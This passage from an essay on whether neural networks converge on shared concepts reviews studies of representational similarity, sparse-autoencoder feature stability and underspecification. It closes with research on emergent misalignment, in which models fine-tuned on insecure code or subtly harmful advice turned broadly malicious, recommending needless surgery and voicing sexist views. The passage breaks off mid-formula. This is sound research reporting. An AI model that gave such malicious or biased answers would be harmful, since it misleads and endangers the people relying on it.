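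Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each went with the wrong picture, and measuring how high the best match could get by chance. They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, named after Plato's student, in which networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods.

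Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global trend. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer, while CKA's chance level grows with the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies. When researchers correct the best match over all layers, the correction depends on the layer with the highest chance level, even if another layer gave the best match. If that chance level rises faster than the score as models get larger, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

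| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence doesn't establish global convergence, since two of the families had only three sizes each. Scaling the activity differently also reversed the trend in BLOOMZ at the halfway layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the result that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction can depend on how the activity is scaled.

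Another attempt to show global agreement uses the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models shared more of these links, even after the correction, although agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. But the shortest network always includes a link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 percent of those the models shared, so most of this global agreement is again neighbour overlap.

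Neighbour overlap also depends on how many items the collection contains. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be another kind of vehicle. Among millions, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the overlap between their nearest 1 percent stayed stable. They conclude that images and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them.

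Counting ten neighbours among 15 million is a much stricter test than counting ten among a thousand, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to that. In their experiment, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third. The reduction was about 14 percent between two vision models, and less than 1 percent between copies of one language model with different random seeds. So a stricter test doesn't sharply reduce the overlap when the models have enough in common.

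Koepke and colleagues also found that six language models, reading the same captions, ranked the similarities among pictures of a single category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Within categories, they found that agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent as high as agreement between two vision models, but over the whole collection it was only 51 to 58 percent as high. This complicates the view that models agree on coarse distinctions and disagree on fine ones.

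### The world, the text or the architecture

Language models might agree because they learn about the same world, because their developers use much of the same text, or because nearly all of them are transformers. Shared text can't explain why a model trained only on pictures agrees with one trained only on text. But two language models agree much more closely than that, so the closer match needs a further explanation.

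Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, attribute much of the similarity between large models to architecture. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models from eight families. The average CKA between models was 0.612. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, CKA rose to 0.864 and neighbour overlap rose from 0.435 to 0.592. Hermann and Lampinen had similarly found that training image networks on textures made them less alike.

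Similarity between untrained models can't come from anything they have learned. It may come partly from the inputs as well as the architecture, because both models receive the same questions and a random network often responds similarly to similar inputs. The untrained score of 0.612 also can't be used to work out how much of the trained score of 0.864 is due to architecture. Training can replace the original arrangement altogether, so the two scores may reflect entirely different structure.

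The average for trained models also combines very different scores from earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where its activity showed whether it would answer correctly. The trained models scored 0.875 before that point, slightly above the untrained average, and 0.274 after it. They represented questions in very similar ways, but their later processing of those questions was much less similar.

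Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on questions that few models answered correctly. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four models got right and 0.830 on those that at least ten got right. One would expect the reverse if the similarity came from an accurate model of the world. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic permits few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits Huh and colleagues' idea that demanding tasks leave fewer possible representations.

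A smaller study shows how much the choice of measure matters. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared four models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Google. For the one pair he could also test with random weights, CKA was about 0.01 after training and 0.8 before it, but neighbour overlap was higher after training (0.18 to 0.30) than before it (0.05 to 0.06). He attributes the low CKA to a few very large values in the trained networks' activity, which can dominate that measure. That explanation can't fully account for Usama and Chang's result, because their untrained models scored higher on both measures.

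Three of the four models read text from left to right, while Google's FLAN-T5 uses the words on both sides of each word. The three left-to-right models resembled one another more (CKA of 0.16 to 0.42) than any of them resembled FLAN-T5 (0.01 to 0.11). Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that a model's architectural family predicted similarity better than its developer or data source did. When similarity was measured by neighbour overlap instead, the two ranges largely coincided, so that result was inconclusive.

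No two models came from the same developer, so the design can't show much about developers. FLAN-T5 was the only model of its kind, and it differed from the others in both architecture and training objective. Two models ran in a compressed form, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether each model gave similar activity to pairs of related words, such as "doctor" and "hospital", and to pairs of synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch". For related pairs, the effect was statistically significant at all five tested layers in two models and at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5, and it narrowly missed significance in the fourth model. For synonyms, it was significant at every layer only in Mistral-7B. He takes this as a sign that the models mostly pick up which words occur together in text. However, with only 12 pairs of each type, the test could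 easily miss a real effect for synonyms.

These causes are hard to separate by comparing finished models, because their architecture, data and training methods all vary at once. A controlled experiment would vary one factor and hold the others fixed, as *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) does for data and tasks. The same pictures or text can be labeled in different ways, so its experiments can change how much two models' tasks overlap without changing the underlying data. Usama and Chang cite the results as evidence that shared data and shared tasks both make models more alike.

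The training procedure can affect whether two networks learn the same internal arrangement, even when their architecture and data are the same. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to compress their input and reconstruct it. Many different internal arrangements give equally good reconstructions, and under plain gradient descent the random starting weights determined which one a network learned. All 48 pairs of these networks failed the tests for matching neighbours and distances at every finite amount of data tested, as did all 500 pairs in a calculation that assumed unlimited data. With weight decay, a common setting that continually shrinks the weights during training, the networks agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards.

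A small change in procedure therefore made these networks more alike, but more data did not. The effect was weaker in more realistic image networks. Shi and colleagues predicted that without weight decay these networks would disagree about neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed.

### Records that people made

Agreement between vision and language models is weaker evidence about the world than it would be if pictures and text were independent records of it. People photograph things that interest them, with cameras built for the light that human eyes can see, and they write about many of the same things. A vision model and a language model may both acquire a concept of a car because people photograph cars and write about them. On this view, the models converge on the world as people encounter and record it, in which dogs and chairs appear more often than quarks and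 galaxies.

A natural reply is that broader data should make models converge more widely. If developers added satellite pictures, medical scans and protein structures, a capable learner would have to find whatever structure these have in common. Disagreement between models trained on narrow data would then show only that the data were too narrow. Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks supports this reply, because each new kind of data adds constraints that a representation has to satisfy.

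The objection applies to the new data too. Engineers choose what a satellite photographs and at what resolution, and the categories of human medicine shape a collection of scans. Data from many scales also might not combine into one picture. Physicists treat light as rays for some purposes and as waves for others. Where rays come to a focus, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while wave theory predicts a pattern of fringes. A learner that studied both scales might likewise keep several partial descriptions, each useful in its own range.

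This shows that human choices affect the data, but not that those choices determine what a learner finds in them. Instruments sometimes detect things nobody was looking for. In 1964, for example, two radio astronomers found the faint background radiation from the early universe while trying to get rid of noise in an antenna. The objection is more persuasive against the claim that all capable minds will share one set of concepts than against the claim that broader data will make models more alike.

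Why large models share concepts matters for alignment because it affects how long they will keep sharing them. If the structure of the world produces the shared concepts, any sufficiently capable system should learn them. If human records produce them, the agreement depends on developers continuing to train on those records, and a system that learned mainly from simulations or its own experiments could acquire different concepts.

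### One concept inside an average

These similarity scores are averages over many items. If a concept matters for one item in 10,000, a test on 1,024 items has about a 90 percent chance of including no example of it. Koepke and colleagues' larger collections don't solve this, because their scores still average over the same 1,024 starting items, and the millions of others serve only as possible neighbours. Even if a test started from a million items, complete disagreement about the neighbours of the 100 relevant ones would lower the average by only 0.0001.

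Two models can have a low average similarity and still agree about a particular concept. For example, they may arrange animals and vehicles quite differently but both separate trees from everything else. To find out whether they share a concept, a researcher has to compare them on items for which that concept matters.

Two models can agree perfectly on neighbours and still draw a concept's boundary in different places. For example, both could place a banana plant among the same ten plants but separate trees from other plants at different points within that group. We also can't tell from the scores which variables a model uses, because a model that stores wood and height separately can have exactly the same similarities as one that stores two suitable mixtures of them.

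*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this difficulty to what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. A variable that activates for every tall, woody plant in the forest photographs may represent wood, height, or the presence of either, and a similarity score can't show which, even if two models share the variable. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

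## Rare concepts

Rare concepts barely affect average similarity scores, so the agreement between large models is weak evidence for or against premise 2, that having the wrong concept matters less as a situation gets rarer. Experiments have tested whether learners actually agree less about rare concepts, but the results are not clear-cut.

### Frequency, complexity and importance

A concept's frequency is the fraction p of training examples to which it applies, and a rare concept has a small p. A learner sees Np examples of the concept, where N is the size of the training set. A concept that applies to one word in a billion is rare, but a model trained on ten trillion words sees it 10,000 times. Telling two candidate concepts apart depends on the frequency of the cases where they differ, which can be far lower than the frequency of either concept. For example, forest photographs contain many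 trees but hardly any bonsais, which would help a learner distinguish "tree" from "tall tree".

A concept's rarity is separate from its complexity, which is how much calculation a learner needs to tell whether the concept applies. The word "sphygmomanometer" is rare, but checking whether a text contains it is trivial. Grammaticality is relevant to nearly every sentence and takes a lot of calculation to judge.

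A rare concept can also be important to a learner. If a concept applies to a fraction p of examples and having it saves g nats of loss each time, it lowers the average loss by pg. A concept that applies once in 10,000 examples and saves 5 nats each time lowers the average loss as much as one that applies half the time and saves 0.001 nats. This differs from importance to people. A tsunami warning is rare and matters enormously to them, but it affects training only through the loss.

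### Learned perfectly, represented weakly

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report several properties of one input through separate outputs. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Training continued until the network answered both correctly on strings it had never seen. They then measured how much of the network's internal activity each property explained:

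$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|\phi_i-\hat\phi_i(f)\|^2}{\sum_i\|\phi_i-\bar\phi\|^2}$$

Here φᵢ is the activity that input i produces in the last layer before the output, φ̄ is its average, and φ̂ᵢ(f) is the best linear prediction of that activity from property f alone. A score of 1 means the property fully determines the activity, and a score near 0 means it explains almost none of it.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy property and a hard one equally well. The easy property explained over 50 percent of the variance in its internal representations, and the hard one about 5 percent. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap, so part of it comes from the order of learning.

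To test the effect of frequency, Lampinen and colleagues used two easy and two hard properties. One property of each kind was true in half the examples, and the other in a tenth. The network again learned all four perfectly, but the rarer properties explained less of its activity. This may be because a common property produces more updates to the weights, so the network learns it earlier.

However, some of this gap comes from the measure itself. A yes-or-no property that is true in a fraction p of cases has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common properties and 0.09 for the rare ones. If a common and a rare property shifted the activity by the same distance when true, the rare one would still explain only 36 percent as much variance. The complexity result doesn't have this problem, because the two properties compared were true equally often.

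The network represented the hard property weakly, but that representation still controlled its answers. When the researchers pushed the activity along the direction for the hard property, the network's answers about that property flipped and its answers about the easy one stayed the same. However, the two directions in which the activity varied most showed only the easy property, so an engineer who looked no further would have concluded that the network had no concept of the hard one. In alignment work that depends on finding the right variable, a rare concept may therefore be hard to locate even in a network that has learned it perfectly.

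The 2025 follow-up also compared separately trained networks, five for each combination of tasks. Networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. One cause is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, it can check that at least one is on but not both, or it can check whether only the first is on or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate variables. This is an effect of complexity, and the comparison did not vary frequency, so it isn't evidence about rare concepts. Complexity and rarity often occur together in real text, which makes their effects easy to confuse.

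### How often a fact has to occur

Language models let researchers study frequency on a realistic scale, provided the training text is public. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined three such models: OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older GPT-J. They looked at relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. A model represents a relation *linearly* if one formula,

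$$o\approx Ws+b,$$

turns its internal representation s of any subject into the representation o from which it reads off the answer. W and b have to be the same for every country.

They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, then tested the formula by using it to edit the model's activity. For example, if the model answers that Miles Davis played the trumpet, the edit should change the answer to "guitar". The score, called causality, is the share of edits that succeed. For the two OLMo models, they also counted how often each subject appeared near its object in about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

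The correlation between causality and co-occurrence was 0.82. Causality reliably exceeded 90 percent once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The threshold was the same for early OLMo checkpoints and finished models, so causality depended on the co-occurrence count rather than the stage of training.

A thousand occurrences in two trillion tokens is one in two billion. By that standard, very little of what people commonly write about is too rare for a large model to represent neatly, which favors natural abstraction.

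Below the threshold, a model can still get the answers right. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model does it. It may store each star's constellation as a separate fact, as in the pixel game's lookup table.

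The study is observational, and relations that people mention often may also be simpler. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show how many mentions a single fact needs. But frequency was related to scores in a similar way in models trained on different text. A statistical model fitted to OLMo's scores estimated how often terms occurred in GPT-J's training data, and its estimates were within a factor of ten 65 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for always guessing the average. It made large errors on stars, and overestimated the frequency of the constellation Boötes by a factor of 346.

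### Language models that differ only in their seed

None of this shows whether two models agree about a rare case. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tested that directly in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, though for predictions, not concepts. They took five Pythia models at each of five sizes; models of the same size differed only in the random seed. At many points in training, they measured the average KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions.

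At first the models agreed because none of them had learned anything, and they all gave every token about the same probability. By step 256 they had all learned how common each word is, and agreement was at its highest. Then they began to use context, and their predictions moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, even though every model's loss was still falling. After that they slowly came back together, the larger models faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

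Token frequency made a large difference to the later phases. The models kept most of their early agreement on common tokens, but on rare ones they finished further apart than they had been before training. Frequency still had an effect in a regression that controlled for part of speech and model size, so the result is not only due to rare tokens tending to be nouns and common ones tending to be words like "the".

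Two untrained models agree almost perfectly because neither has learned anything, so the comparison with them is not as bad as it sounds. The trained models did get better at predicting rare tokens, but in different ways, as we would expect from premise 3 where data are scarce. The result suggests that learners agree less about rare cases.

The test was limited to 4,662 tokens and to models with at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny today. Larger models also tended to agree more. Moreover, a rare token is not the same as a rare concept. The models agreed closely about the fragment "isexual" (a divergence of 0.06) and very poorly about "LEY" (2.87). Neither string is common, but the letter before "isexual" usually makes it predictable. Models can agree about a token they have seldom seen when the context is informative enough.

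### Training the same dictionary twice

To compare concepts as well as predictions, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders. Each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary is a direction in the network's activity, together with a rule for when the feature is active. If a network had one correct set of features, training the autoencoder on it twice should produce the same dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary with a partner in another's, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine with its partner was at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature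 and for the one that writes it back. Only 30 percent of features were shared on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and 42 percent on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Many of the unshared features made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, a clear example of a rare concept. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary was active on small groups of characters inside longer words.

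The percentage of matched features means little because it depends heavily on the method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports unique matches for only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million, although the dictionary trained on the least data reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well as the one trained on the most.

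### Whether rare features are the unstable ones

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) sorted the features of a Pythia-160M dictionary by how often they were active and measured how similar each was to its counterpart in a second run.

| Times active per million tokens | Number of features | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
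|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Similarity rises steadily with frequency, and Song and colleagues used artificial data to work out why. They created more concepts than the dictionary could hold and made some groups much more common than others. The number of entries for each group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common got about 25 times as many entries. The rare groups shared the remaining entries, which different runs could assign to different concepts. On this account, the instability comes from the size of the dictionary and need not reflect any uncertainty in the network.

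Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent.

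Typical unstable features responded to words beginning with "wr" or "Tro", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to the phrase "so as to". If this pattern holds generally, much of the difference between the dictionaries is in how they represent spelling. To compare the importance of the two groups, the researchers removed features at random and measured the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the unstable features' weaker activity, but removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

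Frequency can be a poor guide to individual features even when averages differ. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which features of a Pythia-70M dictionary would reappear in two other runs. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Frequency scored 0.610, and a combination of six measurements, including frequency, scored 0.869. Leaving frequency out made no difference to the combined score. On GPT-2, frequency did no better than guessing.

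The best single predictor of stability, at 0.816, was *crowding*, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each direction. They also checked that crowded features weren't just matching nearby ones. A stable feature and its partner were active on largely the same tokens (a median correlation of 0.90), but the feature and its second-best match were not (0.03 at most). Crowded regions may hold concepts the network uses heavily, so that every run's dictionary includes entries for them.

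These results are mostly consistent with the table because Lim and colleagues left out any feature that was active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. The first two rows of the table lie entirely below that limit. Above it, mean similarity rises only from 0.84 to 0.89 between the two large groups, and similarity varies much more than that within each group. So frequency seems to matter a great deal for the rarest features but not much for the others. However, while Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features were shared with no other run, they also found that many unshared features were active more often than features shared with all eight.

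A feature's importance is also an unreliable guide to whether it will reappear in another run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing them worsened GPT-2's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 failed to reappear in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. They traced this to a few enormous values in the network's activity, which put nearly all of its variance along a single direction. Each run represents that direction with a different handful of features, and removing any one of them makes predictions much worse. When they removed the direction before training, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the most important features reappeared in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

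### One network, many dictionaries

All these autoencoder studies vary the dictionary and keep the network fixed, and this limitation matters more here than any of their percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 dictionaries all describe one GPT-2. If a feature appears in only three of them, that reflects the autoencoder, and a second GPT-2 might still have the concept. Even a feature that appears in all 96 might be absent from a second GPT-2.

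The unstable features are also less arbitrary as a group than they look individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy much the same region of the network's activity, or *subspace*, in every run. Different sets of features can describe the same subspace, just as a surveyor can map the same field using either north and east or north-east and north-west as axes. To test whether this could produce the instability, the researchers built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar planes. They caution that this shows only one way instability can arise, and that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

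One dictionary might list wood and height while another lists two mixtures of them, and more data may not resolve the difference. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge as data increase if, among other conditions, the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

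Matching directions is also an imperfect test because two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared removing a feature from an image network with removing its partner from another dictionary. The two removals had nearly the same effect for between 12 and 70 percent of pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary.

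The dictionary studies are therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than one would expect from their number. Fehlauer and colleagues' Pythia models are better evidence of whether learners disagree, because they were separate models.

### Building a rare concept from common ones

Whatever these measurements show, a defender of natural abstraction can reply that most rare concepts are built from common ones. If two learners agree about the parts, they may not need many examples of the whole.

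Take "left-handed dentist". Suppose one person in ten is left-handed and one in 2,000 is a dentist, so that about one in 20,000 is both. A learner might never have come across the phrase. But anyone who is left-handed and a dentist is a left-handed dentist, and nobody else is, so the two parts settle every case. If C is the combined concept, A and B are its parts, and the subscripts stand for the two learners, then

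$$P(C_1\ne C_2)\le P(A_1\ne A_2)+P(B_1\ne B_2).$$

Suppose the learners agree about who is a dentist but disagree about the handedness of one person in a thousand, perhaps people who write with one hand and throw with the other. If such people are no more common among dentists than elsewhere, the learners disagree about one dentist in a thousand. That is one person in two million, or about 1 percent of the number of left-handed dentists. By combining the two concepts, the learners get a rare concept that is almost as precise as its parts, without seeing any examples of it.

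The inequality alone guarantees much less. Fewer than one person in a thousand is a dentist, so a disagreement rate of one in a thousand allows the learners to disagree about every dentist. That would be a strange coincidence for dentists, but for some combinations it would not be. The learners from the forest agree about nearly everything they call a tree, but if they are asked to find "trees on a banana plantation", one finds a few and the other finds thousands.

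Composition can also fail when the learners agree about the parts. Suppose both have read "stone tree" as a name for the fallen trunks in a petrified forest, where minerals have replaced the wood. One learner takes a stone tree to be stone in the shape of a tree, while the other takes it to be a tree that has turned to stone. Every trunk in the forest fits both ideas, but a marble carving of an oak fits only the first, and a petrified trunk that has crumbled to gravel fits only the second. The learners can agree about every piece of stone and every living tree and still disagree here, because the meanings of "stone" and "tree" don't determine how the two combine.

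The defender can answer that learners also pick up the way of combining words from common examples. English has stone lions and paper aeroplanes, which are named for their shape, and a learner that has seen thousands of these phrases has reason to include the marble oak. But English also has fossil fish and petrified wood, which are named for what they used to be. A learner follows whichever precedent it finds more similar, and that depends partly on its inductive bias. The grammar experiments give some support to both sides. Practice with statements taught some networks the right rule for questions, but in another experiment practice with verbs did not help with questions at all.

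Merullo and colleagues' results offer the reply some indirect support. A formula estimated from eight examples worked for nearly every other pair in a common relation, so a model that has such a formula could in principle apply it to a country that rarely appears in its training data. In that case, only the relation has to be common. The relation for star constellations wasn't common enough, and the model produced its answers mostly without such a formula.

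Even where composition settles a concept's boundary, it can leave undetermined which internal variables a network uses, as the two ways of checking a pair of switches show. Two networks could agree on which people are left-handed dentists even if only one had a single variable for the concept. The difference doesn't affect predictions of how the networks will classify a person, but it matters to an engineer who wants to attach a goal to the concept, because the other network has only separate variables for being left-handed and being a dentist.

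## Concepts applied outside the training distribution

Two learners who have never met a left-handed dentist can still agree about left-handed dentists, because the concept combines familiar parts in a familiar way. Many cases outside the training distribution don't combine familiar parts in this way, and the training data don't limit how far two learners can disagree about them.

Suppose situations occur with frequency p(x) in training and q(x) in later use, and a learner's loss in situation x is ℓ(x). Then

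$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x)\;\le\;\max_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x).$$

Misclassifying the rare bonsais added only 0.00046 to the height-sorting learner's average loss. In a nursery where one plant in ten is a bonsai, the ratio q/p is 1,000, so the same mistake adds 0.46. For the banana plant, p(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the inequality sets no upper limit on the loss.

Cases outside the training distribution vary in how strange they are. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an alignment researcher, describes a continuum from a car in a new colour to a change in what people think the world is made of, as when relativity replaced Newton's physics. The banana plant is near the easy end. It combines familiar features in a new way, since the forest had tall plants and plants without wood, and any botanist can say whether it is a tree.

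A new kind of situation is harder because people may not have decided how the concept applies to it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. A police robot using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People had to decide which features mattered, and they mostly settled on brain death. People will have to decide again if doctors learn to repair brains.

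### Equal scores, different rules

Nearly all the experiments test new combinations, because these have a right answer to score against. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further (*fine-tuned* it) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

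On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same label 93 percent of the time on average. But a learner can do well on such examples by answering "it follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where this shortcut fails and guessing would score 50 percent.

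| Sentence pair (the second does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 72 | 45 |
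| The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Every copy had the same architecture and learned prior, so neither can explain the spread in the first four rows. In the last row the copies agree again, but on the wrong answer. A shared inductive bias can make the copies agree off-distribution without making them correct. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that the copies that used syntax and the copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

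McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks will converge as reliably as children do only if they have stronger inductive biases or training sets with more of the constructions where the shortcut fails.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in systems close to those that companies deploy. They distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which relying on a misleading cue improves performance on the training data, so every model learns it. Retraining with another seed reproduces that failure, but when the data don't determine which cue a model learns, the fault varies from seed to seed.

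Fifty copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet varied in accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on 51 percent of the pictures, compared with 16 percent on ImageNet. The copies' higher error rate on ObjectNet (74 percent, against 24 percent on ImageNet) makes this difference less striking, because models that make more mistakes have more room to disagree.

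Some variation between seeds also comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution the test set came from. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this effect and found that accuracy varied more than randomly scattered errors would produce on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet.

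Two models for detecting eye disease had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies) on four familiar types of camera, but differed clearly on a fifth type that neither had seen. In another test, 100 copies of BERT learned to rate how similar two sentences are, and their ratings all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned a profession, some copies relied on gender far more than others. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

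### Emergent misalignment

In these experiments, what a model learned depended largely on chance. In *emergent misalignment*, by contrast, model after model generalizes in the same unexpected way. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned language models to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "behave badly", and the models followed the general one.

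Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied why. They report that a survey of experts, registered in advance, had failed to predict the effect. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write subtly harmful answers to ordinary questions about health, money or extreme sports, then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on these answers. Every one became broadly misaligned. The models recommended unnecessary surgery as a way to earn extra money, for example, and said that women should support men as leaders.

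After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, one model gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects failed to teach the model to give bad advice only on medical questions. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became generally misaligned. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent that, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

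They obtained the narrow solution with a penalty. Training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{medical}}+\beta\,D_{\text{other}},$$

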